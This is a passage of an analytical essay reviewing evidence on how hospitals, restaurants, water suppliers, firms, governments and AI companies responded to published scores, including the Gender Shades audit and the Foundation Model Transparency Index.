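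One of the studies counted as positive is evidence for confidential feedback, not publication. Ontario gave hospitals confidential reports on bypass surgery from 1994 to 1998 and then made the reports public. Risk-adjusted deaths were 29% lower in the confidential period than in the years before reporting, and they didn't fall further after publication. Publication can't have caused the earlier fall, though deaths may have stopped falling because hospitals had already made the easiest improvements.

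Prang and colleagues called evidence "moderate" if more than half of the studies showed significant benefits. Only five of the ten studies of choice did, which falls short of that threshold, and two of those five were only partly positive. In a Dutch trial, family doctors sent slightly more breast cancer patients to hospitals with better scores, but the scores made no difference to referrals for cataracts or for hip and knee replacements.

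Their conclusion about provider change has a similar weakness. They rated the evidence from primary care as "strong" because all seven papers were positive, but five of the seven came from Hubei, where the results were mixed, and three of those five seem to use data from the same trial.

The reviews also covered different providers. Prang and colleagues left out nursing homes, where star ratings did affect which home some residents chose, so their count may understate how often users respond. *Public Reporting Systems in Health Care and the Underconceptualized Technical Substrate* (Damalie, Suomi and Mahmoud, 2026) found 233 studies of public reporting systems, 67% of them from the United States, where patients and insurers often have more choice of provider than elsewhere.

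AHRQ's and Prang's reviews both found more evidence of change among providers than among users. Neither review can show how much of the providers' change depended on publicity, because most of the studies compared a public report with no report rather than with a private one. A reviewer quoted in AHRQ's *Comparative Effectiveness Research Review Disposition of Comments Report* (2012) objected to treating publication as an intervention, calling it a vehicle for information and arguing that what matters is how people use the information. Surveys and interviews are the best source on that, although they record only what people say and can't show what would have happened without the score.

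### Who sees the score and can read it

Many people who could use a published score never look at it. *Comparative Quality Indicators for Hospital Choice* surveyed 503 French family doctors, and more than 84% said they never used public quality indicators when choosing a hospital for a patient. Over 90% often or always relied on their own experience.

Staff inside the provider may not see the score either. *Perceived barriers to effective implementation of public reporting of hospital performance data* (Canaway, Bismark and colleagues, 2017) draws on 34 interviews with 41 people from Australian hospitals, professional bodies, governments, insurers and patient groups. Australia's public hospitals must report to a national website, MyHospitals. In 9 of the 12 interviews with providers, people complained that clinicians were too little involved in the system or got too little feedback from it.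 Some said the data went into a "black hole". About two-thirds of those interviewed thought the reports had little or no effect on patients' decisions.

Scotland tried reports written for clinical staff and took care not to damage any hospital's reputation. According to Bevan and Hamblin, evaluations found that the reports reached few people and were hard to interpret. More embarrassing reports might have drawn more attention, but these also had poor data and weak risk adjustment, so protecting hospitals' reputations may not have been the main problem.

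Even specialists misread comparisons. Bernet, Flückiger and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a new design solution*, tested two displays of Swiss data on falls and pressure injuries. The existing display, a caterpillar plot, shows each hospital's estimated result and margin of error as a bar and lines the bars up in order. Readers tend to treat the order as a ranking, but the plot can only show whether a hospital is better than average, average or worse. The new display gives each hospital a coloured symbol and puts the details on a second screen.

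The researchers randomly assigned one display to each of 200 hospital directors, quality managers and others who work with these data. Two-thirds of them had taken part in the national measurement at least three times.

| | Caterpillar plot | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Counted the better and worse hospitals correctly and recognised an average one | 13% | 56% |
| Said the average hospital had no need to act | 54% | 45% |
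| Said the average hospital needed to act | 22% | 39% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 43 | 53 |

The new display was much easier to read, although the old one might have done better with colours and a fuller legend. Reading the new display correctly didn't lead people to the decision the researchers considered right, which was to leave an average hospital alone. Bernet and colleagues suggest that the extra details, such as trends in other measures, influenced people's answers. Those people weren't obviously wrong, since one person interviewed for the same study wanted average hospitals compared with the top 10% to give them a reason to improve.

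### Whether staff believe it

Doubts about data come up in almost every survey. *Public release of hospital quality data for referral practices in Germany* collected 147 critical comments from referring doctors about a hospital ranking. The largest group (38) concerned the underlying data, including the risk that hospitals manipulate them. In 16 of the 34 Australian interviews, people questioned the consistency or rigour of the data.

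Some of these doubts are reasonable. In August 2016, most of the figures on MyHospitals dated from 2013–14. Hospitals in Ontario also received figures from before a large change in treatment. A Swiss interviewee said that hospitals could fairly object that a two-year-old result no longer described them. Another had heard that some hospitals called the day they recorded patients' falls "the lying day".

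But people with bad scores also have a motive to blame the data, and they sometimes act on scores they don't believe, as hospitals in Wisconsin's public report did. Belief probably matters more when a report is confidential, because a manager who doubts a private score can ignore it without consequences.

### What the score tells staff to change

Staff who accept a bad score still have to find its cause. Prang and colleagues suggest that hospitals respond better to measures that point to an action, such as prompt surgery, than to measures like the caesarean rate. The Italian region of Lazio published both kinds of measure in one programme.

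| | Lazio | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients who had angioplasty within 48 hours | 22.5% → 29.4% | 22.5% → 27.1% |
| Hip fractures operated on within 48 hours | 11.7% → 15.8% | 29.4% → 28.6% |
| Births by caesarean | 34.6% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 28.1% |

Lazio improved more than other regions on the two measures of speed and did worse on caesareans. A hospital that operates too late on hip fractures can check whether scans, operating schedules or weekend staffing are causing the delay. A high caesarean rate reflects many separate judgements by doctors and mothers, and the figure alone doesn't show which to change. But Lazio also began far behind on hip fractures, so it had more room to improve there.

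*Exploring variation in the use of feedback from national clinical audits* describes how a score led to a change in an English urology department. A national report showed that its patients' length of stay was out of line with other hospitals'. The surgeon responsible for the audit trusted the figures and took them to a regular meeting on the quality of care. The department then arranged for patients to go home at weekends instead of waiting until Monday. This is one surgeon's account, but it links the score to a cause and to people who could address it.

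An outcome score can prompt improvement even if it doesn't show what caused the result, as death rates did among Pennsylvania's heart surgeons. A surgeon controls much of what happens in an operation, which may make it easier to find what went wrong.

### Authority, money and the next report

Some changes need permission or money that the people who receive the score don't have. For example, a surgeon can switch to a different implant but can't add an operating session. Getting It Right First Time, an English programme to improve orthopaedic surgery, visits hospitals to discuss their practice. *Mixed methods evaluation of the Getting it Right First Time programme* draws on 50 interviews at six sites. Surgeons who wanted to do more operations per day had to negotiate for theatre time within the hospital, and hospitals that wanted to stop performing rare operations in small numbers had to form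 networks with neighbouring hospitals. Visits achieved most when their aims matched the hospital's existing priorities, and less when managers had more urgent problems, such as financial pressure.

American data fit these accounts. After Hospital Compare began, hospitals with many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, improved less than hospitals with few. The difference in improvement was about 1.5 percentage points for heart attack care and similar for heart failure and pneumonia. Lack of money is a plausible reason, but these hospitals also differ from others in their staff, patients and locations.

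A legal duty to report may make people with authority pay attention to the results. Reporting is voluntary for private hospitals in Australia. One private provider told Canaway and colleagues that a legal requirement would make both the speaker and the governing board pay attention, whether or not the public did.

It is less clear how much providers' responses depend on expecting another report. If they respond mainly to news about their own standing, the first report should have the largest effect. In South Korea, the national caesarean rate fell slightly after the first of several published reports, and the later ones had no detectable effect. *National quality and performance system for Divisions of General Practice* also cites suggestions that providers' responses fade.

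If providers are protecting their reputations, expecting another report should keep them working to improve. The results from Wales after it stopped publishing league tables support this. Few health care studies can settle the question. When a reviewer asked AHRQ's team how quickly changes appear and how long they last, the team replied that most of the research doesn't address this.

### How well the evidence supports each condition

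Researchers have tested few of these conditions by experiment. "Association" in this table includes comparisons between places or providers that nobody assigned at random.

| Condition | Support | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The score reaches people in the provider, or above it, who can act | Association | Tanzania's rankings reached head teachers and officials but few parents, and low-ranked schools improved |
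| Outsiders whose opinion or custom matters to the provider also see it | Experiment | Private schools in Rajasthan gained most when parents also saw the comparison, though the group was tiny |
| Readers can interpret it | Experiment, for understanding only | The new Swiss display improved reading but not decisions |
| Staff believe the data and think them current | Staff reports only | Widespread complaints, but Wisconsin hospitals acted despite their doubts |
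| The score points to something staff can change | Association | Lazio's hospitals became faster but did not reduce caesareans |
| Staff have the authority and money to change it | Association | Hospitals with many Medicaid patients improved less; English surgeons had to negotiate for theatre time |
| The provider expects another score | Association, with mixed results | Welsh schools fell behind when the tables ended; later Korean reports had no clear effect |

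Staff complain a great deal about data quality, but there is more evidence that action depends on their authority to make changes, or on whether the cause can be fixed, than on the quality of the data. Better data may be worth having for fairness alone, but a government that spends its whole budget on them could still see no change if the ward that gets the score can't hire another nurse. A direct test would publish the same kind of score for every hospital and randomly offer some of them money or a senior manager responsible for the response.

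### A simple grade or detailed data

The public and providers need different information from a report. A patient choosing a hospital may want one clear grade. A ward manager who wants to prevent falls needs to know when they happen and to which patients, so a grade of "below average" is almost useless to the manager. One Australian official told Canaway and colleagues that information should be presented differently for accountability, consumer choice and improvement. The researchers suggest a national website designed only for the public, with separate reports for professionals.

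However, separate reports can give providers different priorities. In a randomised study in Michigan that Prang and colleagues review, people encouraged to use a public report chose family doctors with higher patient satisfaction, but not significantly better clinical scores. A doctor who wants to attract such patients has more reason to work on satisfaction, even if a private clinical report recommends other improvements. A single overall grade can let providers raise their result by improving in only one area. Florida's schools, for example, could escape an F by improving in writing alone.

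*Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* reports that from 2012 German hospitals' public reports included 182 of 430 quality measures. A possible shortfall can also lead to a "structured quality dialog", in which experts investigate the hospital's results. This gives the hospital a chance to find the cause and adds oversight that a website can't provide. But 182 measures are far too many for most patients. Later German ratings also showed no overall improvement in quality.

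The Swiss display gives everyone a coloured overview and offers trends and margins of error to those who want them. Both use the same results, so staff who reduce falls should eventually see the hospital's colour change too. Wisconsin's public report also came with private details for each hospital, but no group received the ranking without them, so we can't tell from the study whether the details helped.

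## Companies and governments rated by outsiders

Company managers can often act on a bad score faster than managers of public hospitals or state schools, because they control their own budgets. But company managers may have less reason to care about the score, especially if the scorer has no power over them. Researchers have studied how restaurants, water suppliers, industrial firms and national governments responded to scores from bodies ranging from local inspectors to the World Bank.

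### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing each restaurant a grade card after its next inspection, with an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results.

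In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that compulsory display of hygiene grade cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. Every restaurant in the data eventually got a card, so the estimate relies on comparing scores before and after the cards were introduced. Scores had fallen after the broadcast, probably because inspectors became stricter, so part of the rise could be a rebound.

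The evidence on diners is stronger. Inspections happened at random times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had a card with others still waiting for one. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales didn't change when its score did. Compulsory cards raised sales by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered them by about 1% at those with a C. Average sales were about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more a year than a B.

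Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display their cards, and scores there rose by 3.25 points. The rise could reflect the unravelling that Grossman predicted, or owners may have been preparing for compulsory display, which most cities adopted within a year. Diners didn't seem to punish restaurants that hid a bad grade. Jin and Leslie suggest that people assumed a restaurant with no card was still waiting for its inspection.

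Higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards appeared, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors had started to overlook a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have missed an A by a point or two. However, violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation, fell by 19%. Inspectors can't ignore these as easily, because the next inspector would see them too.

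### Did fewer people fall ill?

Jin and Leslie's best-known result is that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. They calculated that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so restaurants must have improved. The result widely influenced policy. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting restaurant grades.

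Ho and colleagues then showed that the fall probably had another cause. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California a few years earlier, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Illness was already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its cards, and it fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

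| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (cards from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had introduced grades in those years, they found almost the same "effect" as in Los Angeles. They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food-related illnesses were falling there, while other digestive illnesses were rising.

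After they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the cards could still have prevented some illness.

In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that admissions had still clearly fallen relative to central and northern California, but not relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene throughout Southern California.

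Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt this. San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles, and the decline began in 1994. Admissions fell across the whole region at once, although inspectors needed months to reach the county's 20,000 restaurants. They add that Jin and Leslie now accept the corrected model as more trustworthy.

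Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and sales. But Jin and Leslie had used the same hospital admissions to distinguish improvement by restaurants from diners switching restaurants, so the main remaining evidence of real improvement is the building violations. This is almost the reverse of the evidence on heart surgery, where death rates fell although few patients switched providers.

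Results from other places are mixed. Healio (2018) reports that researchers linked New York City's restaurant letter grades to a 5.3% decline in salmonella infections. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, randomised the order in which areas of King County, Washington, received a new restaurant rating system. They found no appreciable effect on illness or food handling.

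### Water suppliers whose customers can't switch

Households can't switch tap water suppliers the way they can avoid a restaurant graded C. In 1996 the US Congress required water suppliers to give customers an annual report listing contaminant levels and any violations of drinking water standards. Larger suppliers had to mail it.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimated that suppliers required to mail the reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%, and violations that affected health by somewhat more.

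The threat of losing customers can't easily explain this. Customers could still complain, and many American water suppliers belong to local governments, whose leaders need votes. Managers may also have wanted to avoid mailing bad news to every household. Violation records can't show which of these mattered more.

Larger suppliers might have improved faster anyway, for instance because they had more money and staff. A change in one state could also have had local causes. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) addressed both problems by matching similar suppliers across the country and comparing how their health-related violations changed between 1990 and 2001. It too found a significant reduction.

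Recorded violations are still an imperfect measure of water quality. Suppliers take many of the samples themselves, so some could have reduced their recorded violations by changing when or where they sampled.

### Firms with poor environmental ratings

Neither study of water suppliers could show whether a bad report has any effect when the law doesn't require reporting. KLD Research & Analytics, a private rating agency, rated large companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. It had no power to fine companies, and when it expanded its coverage, it added hundreds that hadn't asked for a rating.

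Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study how the newly rated companies responded. In an earlier draft, *Shamed and Able* (2007), which covers more than 650 firms, those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms. The difference came mainly from firms that could improve cheaply and from firms in highly regulated industries.

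A company that has never tried to reduce its pollution can often start with simple repairs or technology that its competitors already use. A company that has already made these changes may need a new production process. Both may dislike a poor rating equally, but the second has to pay much more to improve it.

KLD chose which companies to add, so companies couldn't sign up for a rating just before they improved. But the expansion alone doesn't rule out regression to the mean.

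Good ratings may also make companies perform worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies with favourable ratings performed worse afterwards. Comparing poorly rated firms with well-rated ones can therefore overstate how much the poorly rated firms improved. If poorly rated firms cut pollution by 5% and well-rated firms let it rise by 3%, the gap changes by 8 percentage points, although the poorly rated firms improved by only 5%.

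### Changes at firms that nobody scored

Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied how a company's toxic emissions changed when KLD rated more of its peers. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, they tracked companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 and others that remained unrated. Rated companies cut their emissions more when more of their peers were rated, and so did unrated companies in highly regulated industries.

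An unrated company has no score to improve, so it must be responding for another reason. It may want to keep up with competitors or expect to be rated soon. In a regulated industry, it may also fear that inspectors will expect more of every company once some improve. Because unrated companies respond too, comparing them with rated companies will understate the effect of ratings. The Ontario hospital trial may have had the same problem.

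The clearest evidence of such spillovers comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that had broken its rules. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, OSHA issued them when the fine was at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff for press releases to measure the effect of publicity. Employers just below it had also been inspected and fined but got no press release, so Johnson could compare what happened afterwards at workplaces in the same industry near employers on each side of the cutoff.

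Johnson found that other workplaces complied with the rules substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed another 210 inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

Each of these releases named one offender without ranking employers, so they weren't comparative reports. They could have worked partly by reminding nearby employers that OSHA might inspect them next. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were more concerned about their own workers, who might respond to bad publicity in ways that cost the company money. The American Economic Association warns in an article that the releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

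### Governments ranked by the World Bank

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report scored countries on how their laws and regulations affected small and medium-sized businesses. Its overall ranking rewarded rules that made it easier to start and run a company. The report covered 133 countries in its 2004 edition and later expanded to 190, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

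The World Bank had no explicit mandate over countries' business regulation, but governments responded to its Ease of Doing Business ranking. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) used media coverage and data on countries' reforms to argue that the ranking led governments to change their rules. India, for example, had several government agencies work to improve its position.

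The researchers also ran a survey experiment with professional investors and found that a country's rank influenced how they saw its investment opportunities. This gives governments a financial reason to care about their rank, just as schools have reason to care about theirs if they fear losing pupils. But the experiment doesn't show that investors move their money. The data on reforms are also weaker evidence than the results from Johnson's cutoff, because a government that wants to attract business might have changed its rules without a ranking.

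Even a genuine reform may not help businesses much. Within a few weeks, a government can shorten the official procedure for registering a company, while corrupt officials or slow courts continue to cause most of the delay. In a later version of their work, Doshi and colleagues noted that questions remained about the index's accuracy and what governments had to give up for a high rank.

The more serious failure was at the Bank itself. In 2020 it suspended the report because of irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, found that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The Bank ended the report in September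 2021.

Governments' interest in the ranking helped cause the manipulation, because it gave people a reason to press scorers to change the numbers. A rise in the ranking is therefore poor evidence of reform unless someone can check the country's actual laws, though the manipulation doesn't show that earlier reforms were fake.

### Why some responses were stronger

The cases differ in several ways that could explain how strongly providers responded.

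| Scheme | Easiest improvement | Official power behind it | Who could see the result | Risk to the scorer's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Cleaning and minor repairs | County could close a restaurant | Diners and rival restaurants | Inspectors meet the owners they grade |
| Water reports | Depends on the contaminant | Legal drinking water standards | Customers | Suppliers take many of their own samples |
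| KLD ratings | Simple pollution controls | None of KLD's own, but regulators in some industries | Investors and other companies | KLD chose whom to rate |
| Safety press releases | Following existing safety rules | OSHA inspections and fines | Workers, local media and the trade | Low, since OSHA doesn't depend on the employers |
| *Doing Business* | Changing rules on paper | None | Investors and other governments | The Bank's members owned and funded it |

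The evidence is strongest that firms respond more to ratings when improvements are cheap, because Chatterji and Toffel could compare firms with similar ratings but different improvement costs. This also fits with hospital staff saying they need authority and money to act on a score.

The role of regulators is harder to judge. Companies in regulated industries responded most strongly to KLD's ratings, although KLD could not punish them. They may have feared that a bad rating would attract regulators' attention, or they may already have had staff who knew how to cut pollution. *Doing Business* suggests that governments will respond to ratings from an organization with no legal power over them, but the World Bank also lends many of them money.

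**When peers can see the information**, the response can spread well beyond the organisation named, as it did among polluters and employers. This doesn't require a full ranking. A press release about one factory may be enough if managers of nearby factories recognise the same fault in their own.

None of these studies compared an independent scorer with a dependent one, so they can't show how much a scorer's independence adds to providers' response. Independence clearly affects whether scores can be trusted, but many of the Los Angeles inspectors seem to have raised borderline restaurants' scores to an A even though they had no financial stake in the grades. Ho and colleagues also cite Ho's earlier finding that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable.

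Outsiders could detect the Los Angeles problem because they had the score from every inspection and could see that scores clustered at exactly 90. Someone who saw only the letter grades in restaurant windows would have concluded that the city's kitchens were getting cleaner.

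## AI audits and transparency indices: what scored companies changed

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. It reported error rates for products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

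In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products in August 2018 on the same photographs. As a comparison group, they also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
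| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

*"Gap" is the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups with the most and the fewest errors. The four groups combine gender with lighter or darker skin.*

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the auditors had chosen these companies partly for their market share and not for bad results.

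### What the comparison with Amazon and Kairos shows

The comparison group is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points that year, it would have narrowed by 19 points, slightly more than IBM's did. The re-test shows that Amazon and Kairos did worse than the named companies in 2018, but not that they had improved less.

Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to the audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to police. Kairos therefore already knew about the problem and had been exposed to some of the publicity, much like the Ontario hospitals that were still waiting for their own report cards.

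The study can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private feedback either. The auditors sent the three companies the results privately in December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press coverage. IBM had new results ready in time for Buolamwini to present them alongside the original study in February. IBM evidently started work before the public saw its score, but it knew that publication was coming. The auditors promised none of the companies that its results would stay private.

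The software did improve on this test, though the improvement may have been narrow. The auditors hadn't shared their photographs, so the companies couldn't train their software on them, but the published study explained how to build a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the re-test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

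Guessing gender is also a different task from recognising a particular person, so a company could fix the problem *Gender Shades* measured and still sell software that confused one Black woman with another. A 2019 US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

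But as part of the fix, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, whose users had never agreed to have their photos used this way.

In June 2020, after protests against racism across the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress regulated it, and Amazon paused police use for at least a year. The protests probably explain the timing, but campaigners had already used the audit, and a letter from Amazon shareholders cited it when asking the company to stop selling the technology to police. The findings had therefore reached people with some power over Amazon, even though the original audit did not score the company.

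### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies tell the public, while *Gender Shades* measured what a product did. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, about each one's main model.

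The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, the model itself, and how people use it. For example, a developer gets a point for disclosing what it pays the workers who prepare its data, whether the wages are high or low.

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. Two of them independently scored every indicator, then settled their disagreements. The researchers sent each company its draft scores, and eight of the ten companies contested some.

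For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the questions but asked companies to submit reports answering them. Companies could include information they had never published, which the researchers then made public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) again asked for reports for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. When six important companies didn't send one, the researchers compiled the information with help from an AI agent.

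| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| Asked for a report | None | 19 | 23 |
| Submitted a report | None | 14 | 7 |
| Scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest score | 12 (Amazon) | 33 (Adept) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

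Many of the 2025 questions were harder. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained into the model. A few questions became easier, such as those that asked about only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

### Why the averages mislead

In April 2026, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) described the drop in the average score in the latest edition, from 2025, as a decline in disclosure. Stanford University (2025) had warned readers to keep the change of criteria in mind. The list of companies had also changed, which explains much of the drop.

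The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only 6, from 55 to 49. The overall average also fell because the four companies new to the index in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only about 22, and the 2024 leader was no longer included. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, while IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16.

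Six companies have scores for all three years.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Every company faced the same harder questions in 2025, so changes in rank are easier to interpret than changes in score. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among these six to the bottom two. Anthropic finished second even though it was the only one of the six that didn't submit its own report in 2025, which probably lowered its score.

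The rise between 2023 and 2024 should be interpreted carefully for a different reason. The questions were identical, but the researchers searched for the information themselves in 2023 and asked the companies for it in 2024. Information that companies published for the first time through the index added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only 7 points above the 2023 average. Some of those 7 points may have come from older information that the first search had missed.

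As in the *Gender Shades* re-test, companies that had been scored before can be compared with companies that had not. Eight of the companies in the 2024 edition had received a score in 2023 and six had not, and both groups averaged about 58. If a bad public score in 2023 had been the main reason for the improvement, those eight should have been ahead. This doesn't prove that publication had no effect, because the new companies could have read the first edition and prepared. It does suggest that being asked for a report mattered more than having been scored before.

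### What companies stopped disclosing

The cleanest comparison between 2024 and 2025 uses the same company and one of the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues give these examples of companies disclosing less:

| Company | Indicator | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Who supplied the computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
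| Amazon | How it handles new versions of a model | Notice to customers and time to switch | Says it doesn't disclose this |
| Meta | Type and number of chips | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number |
| Mistral | Whether anyone can download the model | Yes | No |

Mistral's lost point matters more than OpenAI's. OpenAI withheld one fact about a supplier, while Mistral's point depended on what it did with the model itself. But the loss doesn't show that Mistral had given up open models, because the index scores only one main model per company, and some companies release other models on different terms.

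Companies also lost points on indicators whose wording had changed. In 2024, Meta described which harmful requests its Llama 2 model should refuse, but it published no equivalent list for Llama 4. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. OpenAI gave much less detail about how it enforces its rules for users.

Companies also became more explicit about refusing to disclose information. Google acknowledged not disclosing information for 30 of the 100 indicators and sometimes gave specific reasons. For example, it argued that disclosing the amount of computation used to develop a model could help competitors or attackers work out how Google had built it. This concern is plausible for some indicators, but IBM and Writer disclosed the amount of computation for their own models.

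### Publishing more without doing anything differently

In the responses the index has recorded, companies mostly published information they already had. In 2024 the average company released something new on 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs and Writer, for instance, disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models. In 2025 companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their draft scores, and their scores rose by about 10 points. Like the companies in *Gender Shades*, they were reacting to private feedback shortly before publication.

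Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models against theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of these disclosures. A customer or regulator can now check what those companies say they do, although the protections themselves may be the same as before.

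There is much less evidence that companies **changed their practice**. Some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports, but this is a change in how they handle disclosure. In 2025, only four of the 13 companies had tested their model's risks before release and published the results with it, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. A company that didn't get the point may have run no tests or may have kept the results to itself, and the index can't distinguish between the two. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that evaluators for the AI Safety Index found four leading companies weakening earlier safety commitments.

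Companies can also decline to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers approached a wider range of companies in 2025, which may explain part of the fall. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the number of reports fell only from nine to seven. Anthropic, one of the two that didn't submit a report, still discussed its draft scores at length.

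Ten companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. If unravelling worked here, customers would assume the worst about companies that didn't disclose, and declining for such reasons would hurt them.

Companies that refuse to submit a report are scored anyway, and refusing lowers their scores. The seven that submitted one averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from the method, since researchers can't find information that a company has never published. A comparison between IBM and xAI therefore partly reflects which of them submitted a report. But the companies without reports were also somewhat less open. On six indicators based on public material, such as terms of use, they averaged 3.5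 points, compared with 4.6 for the others.

### Which companies had a reason to respond

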